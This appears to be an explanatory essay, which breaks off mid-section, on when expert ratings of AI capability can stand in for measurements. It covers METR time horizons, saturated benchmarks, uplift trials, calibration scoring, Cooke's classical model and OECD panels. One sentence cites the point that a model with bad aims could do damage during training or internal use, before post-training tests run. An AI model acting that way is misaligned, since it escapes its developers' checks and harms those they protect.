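# How far expert ratings of AI capability can be trusted in place of measured outcomes

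## What is rated, what is measured and how the two are compared

A claim about what an AI system can do rests either on a measured outcome or on an expert rating. A measured outcome is a result observed under a stated procedure, such as a test score, a timed task or a completed transaction. An expert rating is a knowledgeable person's judgment of what a system can do, or of what some quantity is, made without observing the outcome. For example, an engineer who runs a model on 500 programming problems and counts 410 passes has a measured outcome, while a colleague who guesses "about 400" after using the model for a month has given an expert rating. The rating is also a self-rating if the rater has a stake in what they rate, as a developer has in its own model.

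Published measurements often include ratings. One example is the time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR gives a collection of mostly software tasks to skilled people and to models. It defines each task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeed, then fits a curve that predicts how often a model succeeds at tasks of a given length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes. When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it may use experts' estimates instead, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

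### Four kinds of judgement

Expert ratings of AI come in four kinds, which differ in what anyone would have to do to check them.

A rating of present ability describes what a system can do now. In autumn 2026, METR spent about eleven weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewing Anthropic staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. In principle, someone with access could check this immediately by giving a model such work and examining the result.

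A counterfactual estimate is a judgement of what would have happened otherwise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. Nobody can observe the same person doing the same month's work without AI, so checking the estimate requires a comparison group.

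A forecast can be checked once its date arrives, if the measuring instrument still works then. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her middle guess was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of a figure below about 15 hours or above about 40.

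The last kind is a verdict on whether a model has passed a threshold. Developers' safety policies name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A developer's formal verdict on whether a model has reached one is called a determination. Outsiders give such verdicts too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Such a verdict reduces many kinds of evidence to a yes or no. For an earlier Anthropic report, the evidence included internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of faster research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. People can agree on what all the evidence shows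 and still disagree about where the threshold lies.

A single sentence may combine several kinds of claim, each of which can be wrong separately. For example, "This model would not give a novice dangerous help" combines a rating of what the model can do, an estimate of what the novice could have managed alone, and a judgment about how much help counts as dangerous.

### Why anyone relies on judgement

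Often the tests have run out. A saturated test is one on which systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart or rules anything out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on the first half of that definition for 60 widely used tests of language models. They took the gap between the best score and the fifth best and divided it by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce. Calling the result R, they defined a saturation index as

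S = exp(−R²)

which approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%. On their formula for the standard error, R is about 0.49 and the index about 0.78. If the fifth model had scored 80%, the index would be about 0.002.

Of the 60 tests, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The index measures only how closely scores bunch together, so five models all scoring about 40% would also raise it, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so the evidence is weak.

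The second half of the definition matters more for safety. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is some evidence that a model lacks that knowledge. Once every model gets nearly everything right, the test no longer provides that evidence, and someone has to judge whether the remaining steps between a perfect score and real harm are difficult.

METR had the same problem, and by May 2026 it was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. Cotra illustrates how unreliable an estimate near that limit can be with METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR extended its tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, and the rest of its title calls those capabilities harder to measure. Some of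 the new tasks cannot be scored automatically, so the extended measurement relies more on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one task in which models designed new tests of AI and METR's staff scored them, finding none useful.

Old tests may still be useful. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes attempts to predict performance on harder tasks from the transcripts of questions that models already answer correctly. The transcripts contained information that the scores no longer provided, but the methods did not always work when the kind of task changed.

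Cost is another reason. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a question separates the best models only if it is close to the limit of what they can do. As models improve, writing such questions takes rarer experts. Esposito and Zhang assume that the price therefore rises at an increasing rate, and their supporting data come from a single hiring platform. Large realistic trials cost even more. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, put the cost of an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents built a C compiler, a substantial piece of software, at about $20,000. Their own trial, in which an agent wrote a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on development, and almost all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had approved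 the app. Such trials are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so readers must judge how far one or two cases generalise.

Some outcomes arrive too late to help with the decision. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a powerful model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal use, before anyone runs the tests that come after training. Other outcomes are too harmful to allow, even in a test. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, observe that a model may be able to work out a route to a harmful chemical yet never reveal it in any test that ethics permits. They suggest testing the model on harmless tasks of similar structure and extrapolating to the dangerous ones, but concede that the main scientific problem is finding a scale of difficulty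 common to both. Until someone solves it, the extrapolation will depend on expert opinion.

The interest rate LIBOR came to depend on banks' estimates when the lending it was based on largely stopped. It is relevant to AI ratings because it is the fully documented case of judgement replacing measurement and then failing.

### Bias, noise and calibration

Ratings go wrong in two ways, and the remedies differ. Bias is error that pushes in one direction. Noise is scatter. Esposito and Zhang split a test score into a model's true quality, a systematic error and a random error, and the same sum works for a rating:

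rating = true value + bias + noise

Five experts might estimate that a task takes 14, 15, 15, 15 and 16 hours of human work when it really takes 10. They agree closely but are all wrong, and their error is nearly all bias. Estimates of 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 hours would vary much more, but their average would be exactly right. Averaging more raters reduces noise, in proportion to the square root of their number if their errors are independent, but it does not reduce bias. If all the raters have read the same optimistic reports, their shared error acts as bias however many raters there are, so agreement within a panel is weak evidence of accuracy.

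Ratings given as probabilities can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a rater is calibrated, about 80% of the things they call 80% likely will happen. The usual way to score such ratings is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

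Suppose an expert gives each of ten claims an 80% chance of being true, for instance that a model will pass a particular test, and six come true. Each of the six true claims contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and each of the four false ones contributes (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. Dividing the total of 2.80 by ten gives a Brier score of 0.28. If the expert had said 60% every time, each true claim would have contributed 0.16 and each false one 0.36, for a score of 0.24.

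That 60% does best here is no accident. If a fraction p of the events happen and the expert always says r, the score works out as

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The expert controls only the second term, which vanishes when r equals p. This makes the scoring rule proper, meaning that people get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Many natural-looking rules are improper. If the organiser forgot to square the differences, an expert who believed the probability was 60% would expect to score 0.48 by saying "60%", 0.44 by saying "80%" and 0.40, the best of the three, by saying "100%". Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a suite of proper rules to compare ways of estimating METR's horizons, since those methods also produce probabilities of success.

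The example has only ten ratings, and an expert whose 80% was exactly right would still see six or fewer successes about 12% of the time. Calibration alone also has limited value, because an expert who says "60%" ten times can be calibrated without knowing which six claims will come true. An expert who could say "90%" for those six and "10%" for the other four would score 0.01.

### Randomised trials and uplift

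Measuring calibration requires an event that either happens or does not. A counterfactual estimate has no such event, so researchers study it by measuring uplift, which is the improvement in people's performance caused by access to an AI system. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of novices who simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model. The uplift is the difference in their success rates.

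It is difficult to show that AI caused a result. If people choose whether to use AI, the keen and the skilled may choose it more often, and their results would have been better anyway. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks measured differ from those left out. A randomised trial removes that distortion from the comparison by assigning people or tasks to conditions by chance. Any remaining difference between the groups is then due to either the AI or chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance could produce.

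The uncertainty in a measured uplift is often larger than people expect. If 30 of 100 novices succeed with a model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to roughly 4 to 16, but recruiting 800 novices costs much more than asking one expert for a rating.

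### Measurements can mislead too

It is sometimes right to treat the measured outcome as the truth and judge the rating against it, but a test has its own bias and noise. A test can also give the same answer every time while measuring the wrong thing. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) mentions a "reasoning" test that checks only whether a model remembers facts.

The tasks used to measure AI capability may not represent ordinary work. METR (2026) reported that time horizons on visual computer tasks, where a model must read a screen and click, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. METR's software tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic marking. Kapoor and colleagues add that any task precise enough to test a model is precise enough for a developer to train on, so scores can rise faster than useful ability.

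Tests can also understate ability by failing to draw out what a model can do. An agent may fail a task because it could not pass a website's check for human users. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case from 2024 in which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time on a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it succeeded 71% of the time, or 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a minimum level of ability but never a maximum. A genuine success therefore refutes an expert who said the model could not do the task, but a failure does not refute one who said it could.

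METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to do the tasks, and METR thinks its human times are probably too long because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does the job every day. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. On this evidence, the trend is much more reliable than any single model's horizon. It might still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

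When two numbers conflict, it can be hard to tell which is wrong, as a current dispute shows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) put its agents' success rate at 46% on internal research tasks of two to four hours. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data like these as proof that projections from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He may be right, since real work is messier. But OpenAI's task lengths and success rates are both estimates. If the tasks take people longer than estimated, the agents are doing harder work than the figures suggest, and part of the gap between the projections and OpenAI's results disappears. Timing people on the same tasks would show whether this is so.

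## When expert judgement can stand in for a measurement

Often nobody can run the check that would settle a dispute like the one over OpenAI's figures, so readers have to rely on the rater's judgement. Psychologists have been asking since the 1950s when expert judgement is good enough, and for decades they disagreed. Those who studied firefighters, nurses and chess masters were impressed by the experts' judgement, while those who compared clinicians with simple formulas thought little of the clinicians' judgement.

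Gary Klein had spent much of his career admiring expert judgement, while Daniel Kahneman had been sceptical of it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe trying for several years to pin down where they disagreed, and being surprised by how little they did. Both thought that whether an expert deserves trust depends mostly on the kind of task the expert works on.

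### Regularity and feedback

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The task must have stable links between what the expert can notice and what happens next. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because infants with infections show early symptoms and a nurse who suspects an infection soon learns whether she was right. In one study, nurses could identify infants developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers took them through specific incidents and found a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults.

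Traders, by contrast, can learn little from decades in the market about which shares will rise. If public information reliably showed this, traders would already have bought those shares and raised the price.

A task can be regular without being certain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but good bets pay off more often than bad ones, and players can learn which are which. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands, which gave the patients typhoid and made his hunches come true.

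An expert's confidence is little help in deciding whether their judgement can stand in for a measurement. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure. Confidence tends to depend on how coherent the available information is, and weak information can be coherent. Reputation is not a much better guide. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes the correlation between people's claims to expertise and their later performance as modest.

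Many ratings of AI are more deliberate than intuition. METR's reviewers, for example, spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's data. But deliberate reasoning, like intuition, depends on regularities. A reviewer has to know what a given kind of evidence usually leads to, and that knowledge has to come from earlier cases in which somebody saw the outcome.

### Rain and pneumonia

Weather forecasters meet the conditions about as well as anyone. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow learns the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. Murphy and Winkler studied American forecasting programmes and concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably (*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, 1977).

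The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes the usual contrast between weather forecasters and doctors, taken from the book *Risk Intelligence*. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time, but only about 15% of patients had pneumonia when doctors gave a 90% chance of it.

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to how much each symptom mattered and seemed to take proper account of how common the disease was. If such a doctor gives one patient a 90% chance of pneumonia and another 60%, the doctor may well be right about which patient is more likely to have it but badly wrong about both numbers. Ratings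 like these can stand in for a measured ranking of patients but not for measured probabilities.

The doctors may have stated high probabilities to justify ordering an X-ray, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. A more recent survey is some evidence against this, because its 553 practitioners also overestimated disease when they answered written scenarios and had no patient to protect. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reports that senior physicians put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, when the evidence supports 46% to 65%. For breast cancer after a positive mammogram, they said 50%, when the evidence supports 3% to 9%. Doctors may be cautious out of habit even when they answer questionnaires, or few of them may ever see their estimates compared with what happened.

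Weather forecasters are more reliable on some forecasts than others. Bickel, Floehr and Kim describe an earlier analysis of about 169,000 rain forecasts from The Weather Channel, covering 42 American locations over 14 months. Forecasts less than three days ahead were fairly well calibrated, and longer ones were less so. The Weather Channel also had a policy of avoiding a 50% chance of rain, so its published forecasts did not always match its forecasters' judgement. Kahneman and Klein write that forecasters do better with temperature and ordinary rain than with hail.

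Experts are often good at some parts of their work and poor at others. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein call this fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule. The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether their experienced members performed well. He listed livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and chess masters as good performers, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts as poor ones. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because their performance varied by task. An auditor, for example, may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices and much less skilled at spotting fraud. Someone deciding whether to rely on a rating should therefore ask whether the rater is good at the specific task, rather than whether the rater is an expert.

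### Clinicians against formulas

Another way to test experts is to give a simple formula the same information and see which predicts better. Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in 1954, mostly involving clinical psychologists, and the formulas won in almost every one.

The largest set of studies that Kahneman and Klein cite comes from a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues. It covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which human judges and a mechanical rule had predicted the same kind of outcome. The rule was more accurate than the judges in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65, and less accurate in eight. The rules had some of their largest advantages in predicting college grades, throat infections, job turnover, suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric stays.

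The clinicians did at least as well as the formula in slightly more than half of the studies, though a tie may only mean that both did badly. Grove's team also left out non-human outcomes such as horse races and the weather, and some of the best human judges are weather forecasters. The result is strong evidence about noisy predictions of what people will do or what will happen to them, but weaker evidence about expert judgement in general.

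Kahneman and Klein think the formulas outperform experts mainly because they are consistent. A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg supports this. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using a pool of 861 patients whom others had diagnosed independently. He then fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements, estimating the weight the clinician gave to each of 11 test scales, and tested both clinician and model on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgements they were fitted to. Each model reproduces its clinician's biases and adds no medical knowledge, so it improves on the clinician only by removing noise, the tendency to judge the same profile differently on different days.

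Building a formula to replace expert judgement requires a good list of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, and many similar past cases. Conditions must also stay stable enough that the formula does not go out of date. Lenders had all of these for personal loans, and Kahneman and Klein regard the switch from loan officers to algorithms as a clear improvement.

### Long-range political forecasts

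Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts is the best-known case of expertise failing. Over about fifteen years, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for events inside and outside their own fields, and Tetlock checked the forecasts against what happened. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated and experienced people were no better at long-range political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers.

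Tetlock found that being an expert added nothing on these questions. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and conclude that long-range forecasting of this kind is impossible. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Tetlock's result leaves open whether people chosen in another way could have done better.

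A later tournament provides some evidence for this, at least for shorter questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how Tetlock's team won a forecasting contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The questions concerned current events, and the forecasters were ordinary citizens. From a pool of more than 3,000, the team picked a small group of "superforecasters" by their results so far, ignoring their credentials. How well such people forecast AI is a separate question. This method also requires a track record, which panels on specialised technical subjects seldom have.

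### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model", a way to create a track record for experts in an afternoon. Engineers and scientists have since used it to study nuclear safety, volcanic hazards, food poisoning and the melting of ice sheets. The experts answer seed questions, to which they don't know the answers but the organiser does, or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel on food-borne illness, which asked how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that American inspectors took in 2016 tested positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200.

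Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the procedure. Each expert answers every seed question with three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest number, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. The three numbers, called quantiles, divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the intervals will catch the true values in the proportions

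p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The organiser counts how many true values fell into each interval, divides by the number of questions n, and gets the expert's actual proportions s. The distance between the two is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

which is zero if they match exactly and grows as they diverge. An interval that caught nothing contributes zero to the sum.

Even a perfect expert will be a little off by luck, so the organiser needs to know how large a distance luck could produce. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2nI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four proportions must add up to one and so only three can vary freely. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's 2nI. The lower the score, the harder it is to explain the discrepancy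 by luck.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected out of ten | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% quantile and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the median and the 95% quantile | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

For expert A,

I = 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.044

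so 2nI is about 0.89 and the calibration score about 0.83. No expert can do better on ten questions, because nobody can score half a hit. For expert B,

I = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) ≈ 1.057

so 2nI is about 21.1 and the calibration score about 0.0001. B was supposed to give ranges that would contain the truth nine times in ten, and the truth fell outside seven of the ten.

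The score drops steeply between these extremes. An expert with hits of (2, 3, 3, 2), whose ranges missed four times out of ten, would score about 0.10. The test also becomes stricter with more questions. If A answered twenty questions with the same proportions, A's score would fall from 0.83 to 0.62. Cooke therefore adjusts for the number of questions before comparing experts across studies.

Calibration alone would reward vagueness. If an expert gives extremely wide ranges, they will always contain the true value, and with sensible medians the hits might be (0, 5, 5, 0), which still gives a calibration score of 0.55. So Cooke also scores informativeness, which measures how tightly an expert's probability is concentrated compared with a neutral background, usually an even spread over the whole plausible range. If that background runs from 0 to 100, an expert whose three quantiles are 30,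 50 and 70 has an informativeness of about 0.55. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 give about 1.15, so halving the distance between the outer quantiles roughly doubles the score in this example.

The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, subject to a cut-off:

weight = calibration × informativeness, or zero if calibration is below the cut-off

If A always gives the wider ranges in that example and B the narrower ones, A's weight is about 0.46 and B's is about 0.0001. B appears twice as precise but gets about one four-thousandth of the weight. Cooke designed the weighting this way. Calibration scores vary by many powers of ten and informativeness scores vary very little, so informativeness matters mainly when experts are about equally well calibrated.

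The cut-off is meant to encourage experts to report what they actually believe, because with it the weight behaves in the long run as a proper scoring rule. The theory does not fix the level, so the organiser picks whichever cut-off gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves only a few experts with any weight, and sometimes only one.

To combine the experts' judgements, the organiser takes a weighted average of their whole probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles is easier, but it is a bad mistake. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely and which implies just as much confidence as either of their ranges. Averaging the distributions keeps some probability on both ranges.

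Asking experts how unsure they are can make even a single-number estimate much more accurate. On the Salmonella question, the 48 experts' medians averaged 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true value of 200, with or without performance weights. Over 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from the equally weighted combination and 1.65 times the error from the performance-weighted one. The larger ratio amounts to a reduction in error of about 39%, not the 65% they report.

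### Do the weights work on new questions?

Most experts do badly on seed questions. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In a larger collection by Cooke and colleagues, about three-quarters of the 530 experts in 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05. These were vetted specialists answering questions from their own fields.

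Weighting experts by their scores may not help, because the scores may mostly reflect luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel at random to create imaginary experts, so that a single "expert" might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. They did this a thousand times for each panel. If the scores were due to luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts really are better at this than others, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might explain all the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

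The direct test of performance weights is whether they beat equal weights. They did so in 32 of the first 33 studies when scored on the seed questions, but this is weak evidence because the organisers had set the weights using the answers to those same questions. A fair test needs different questions. The questions the panel met to answer would be ideal, but their answers usually can't be observed soon, which is why a panel was needed. Researchers therefore split the seed questions, set the weights on one part and test them on the rest.

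After Cooke's group published its data in 2008, outsiders began to test whether weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers are known, gives better predictions than weighting them equally (Cooke 2013, *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*). Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng repeated the exercise with 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, then with 40 studies and found none. On these first results alone, an organiser might as well weight experts equally and skip the seed questions.

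Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and they give the example of a coin. One expert says that the probability of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2. Ten tosses give five heads and five tails, so the experts get equal weight and their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If one of the tails is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined probability of tails falls to 0.32. That forecast is then tested on the missing toss, which was a tail. The same thing happens in reverse when a head is removed. Over all ten tosses, these forecasts give the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that the original forecast of 0.5 gives them.

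The bias is real, but the example also supports the critics, because when there are few seed questions, adding or removing one answer can change the weights drastically. The weights were also unstable in a real study, a 2018 panel on ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways of choosing 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but cannot validate the weights in any particular study.

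Tests that hold back more than one question have favoured performance weights. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the questions in 62 older studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights. The median from performance weights was also closer to the truth than the median from equal weights in 74% of about 75 million predictions, though these predictions reuse the same questions and so are far from independent. Colson and Cooke chose to set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and test them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when the collection was extended, a result with about a two in ten million probability of happening by chance.

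Performance weights beat equal weights on calibration multiplied by informativeness, the same product that sets the weights. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better on new questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won overall because their ranges were much narrower. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither score is worrying, and most people making a decision would gladly accept the narrower ranges. Someone who mainly fears an extreme result outside the predicted range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

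Performance weighting uses seed questions to find the good judges on a panel, so the gain also depended on whether the panel had one. The weights improved the combined score by a factor of about 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and by a factor of 1.2 when it was below.

Seed questions also take work. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on the best set of seed questions often takes longer than generating them. An easier option is to skip the seed questions, ask for ranges and combine the distributions with equal weights. This captures a good part of the gain, but the organiser doesn't learn whether the panel included an expert A or only expert Bs.

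### Discussion instead of scores

Many panels reach an answer through discussion. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and anonymously, an organiser sends them a summary of the answers and the reasons, and they revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity stops the most senior person from deciding the answer for the group, and the summary gives experts who misread the question a chance to notice.

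However, the procedure does not compare anyone's answer with a known truth. The answers usually move closer together, which may be progress, but a panel can also converge on a shared error. The summary of first-round answers may encourage this through anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number people have just seen. Kahneman and Klein give an example in which some people are asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, others are asked the same about $30,000, and everyone then estimates the average price. The two groups' average estimates can be expected to differ by as much as $35,000, and the people affected will confidently deny that the number influenced them. A panel's first-round average is a much more persuasive anchor than an arbitrary price.

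Discussion can be combined with seed questions. Cooke and colleagues describe sessions in which experts meet, talk the problem through and then answer individually. This is quicker than interviewing them one by one, though each expert is less engaged. The quality of a panel's best expert made more difference to the out-of-sample results than whether the panel met as a group. Klein contributes the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. The exercise is meant to draw out doubts that people stop mentioning once a group has committed itself, and it might be useful to a developer about to release a model.

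### How ratings of AI fare

It is hard to be an expert on AI systems because developers replace their models every few months, and Shanteau found that experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same. An engineer who has learned which programming errors defeat one model may find that the next model can fix them all. The pace of improvement has been steadier than any list of what models cannot do. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's time horizons found the trend much more dependable than the figure for any one model. This favours a formula over an expert's impression for predicting roughly how capable the next model will be. But the formula needs a reliably measured outcome, and METR's measurements become unreliable at the newest models' level of capability.

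How much feedback experts get depends on what they are rating. A programmer who uses a model all day and runs the code it writes soon learns whether it could do each task, so that programmer's opinion of whether the model can handle the next similar task is probably quite reliable. Feedback is less clear for work that can look right but be wrong, such as a literature review. A person who estimates how long a job would have taken without AI gets no feedback. Forecasters get some, but those who make year-end forecasts get it only once a year.

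Experts get their least reliable feedback when they judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer decides that a model could help someone build a weapon, adds strong safeguards, and no attack follows. The safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. If the developer instead decides that the model is safe and no attack follows, that also proves little, because such attacks are rare whatever a model can do. In both cases, the developer's staff can take the absence of an attack as confirmation and become more confident in their judgement, though they have learned little.

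Expertise can be fractionated, meaning that someone is expert in some parts of a subject but not others, and this makes the limits of their judgement harder to notice. People who build a model know a great deal about it and get constant feedback on parts of their work, such as whether a change in training raised a test score. But they may have had no feedback on how much the model would help a novice in a biology laboratory. A biologist may understand what novices struggle with in the laboratory but know little about the model. Either may feel as sure about the part they don't know as about the part they do.

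Seed questions would be easier to find for AI than for volcanoes. Developers and testers run new models through dozens of tests, and an organiser could ask a panel for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles before the results come out. Ten such questions would be enough to identify an expert like B, but they would be less useful for confirming that an expert is like A, because skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to judging what a determined novice could do with a model. Seed questions are more informative the closer they are to the real question. A panel rating the risk from novices could first predict the results of a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with and without a model. If most of the results fell outside the panel's 90% ranges, the organiser would have good reason to distrust its ranges for the dangerous procedure as well.

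## Expert panels that rate AI on human tests and estimate task difficulty

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their education systems, has come close to running such a check. Between 2016 and 2022 it asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in tests written for people. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe how the OECD chose its methods, write that AI researchers already had plenty of tests, but most covered narrow tasks and many allowed no comparison with people. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills had scores from about 250,000 adults for comparison.

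### Rating AI question by question

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes two rounds of ratings. In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and answered Yes, Maybe or No for each question. In 2021 the OECD assembled a group of 11, six of whom had been in the first. Social scientists who studied AI and the economy recommended some of the first group, other computer scientists recommended the rest, and the first group recommended most of the five newcomers.

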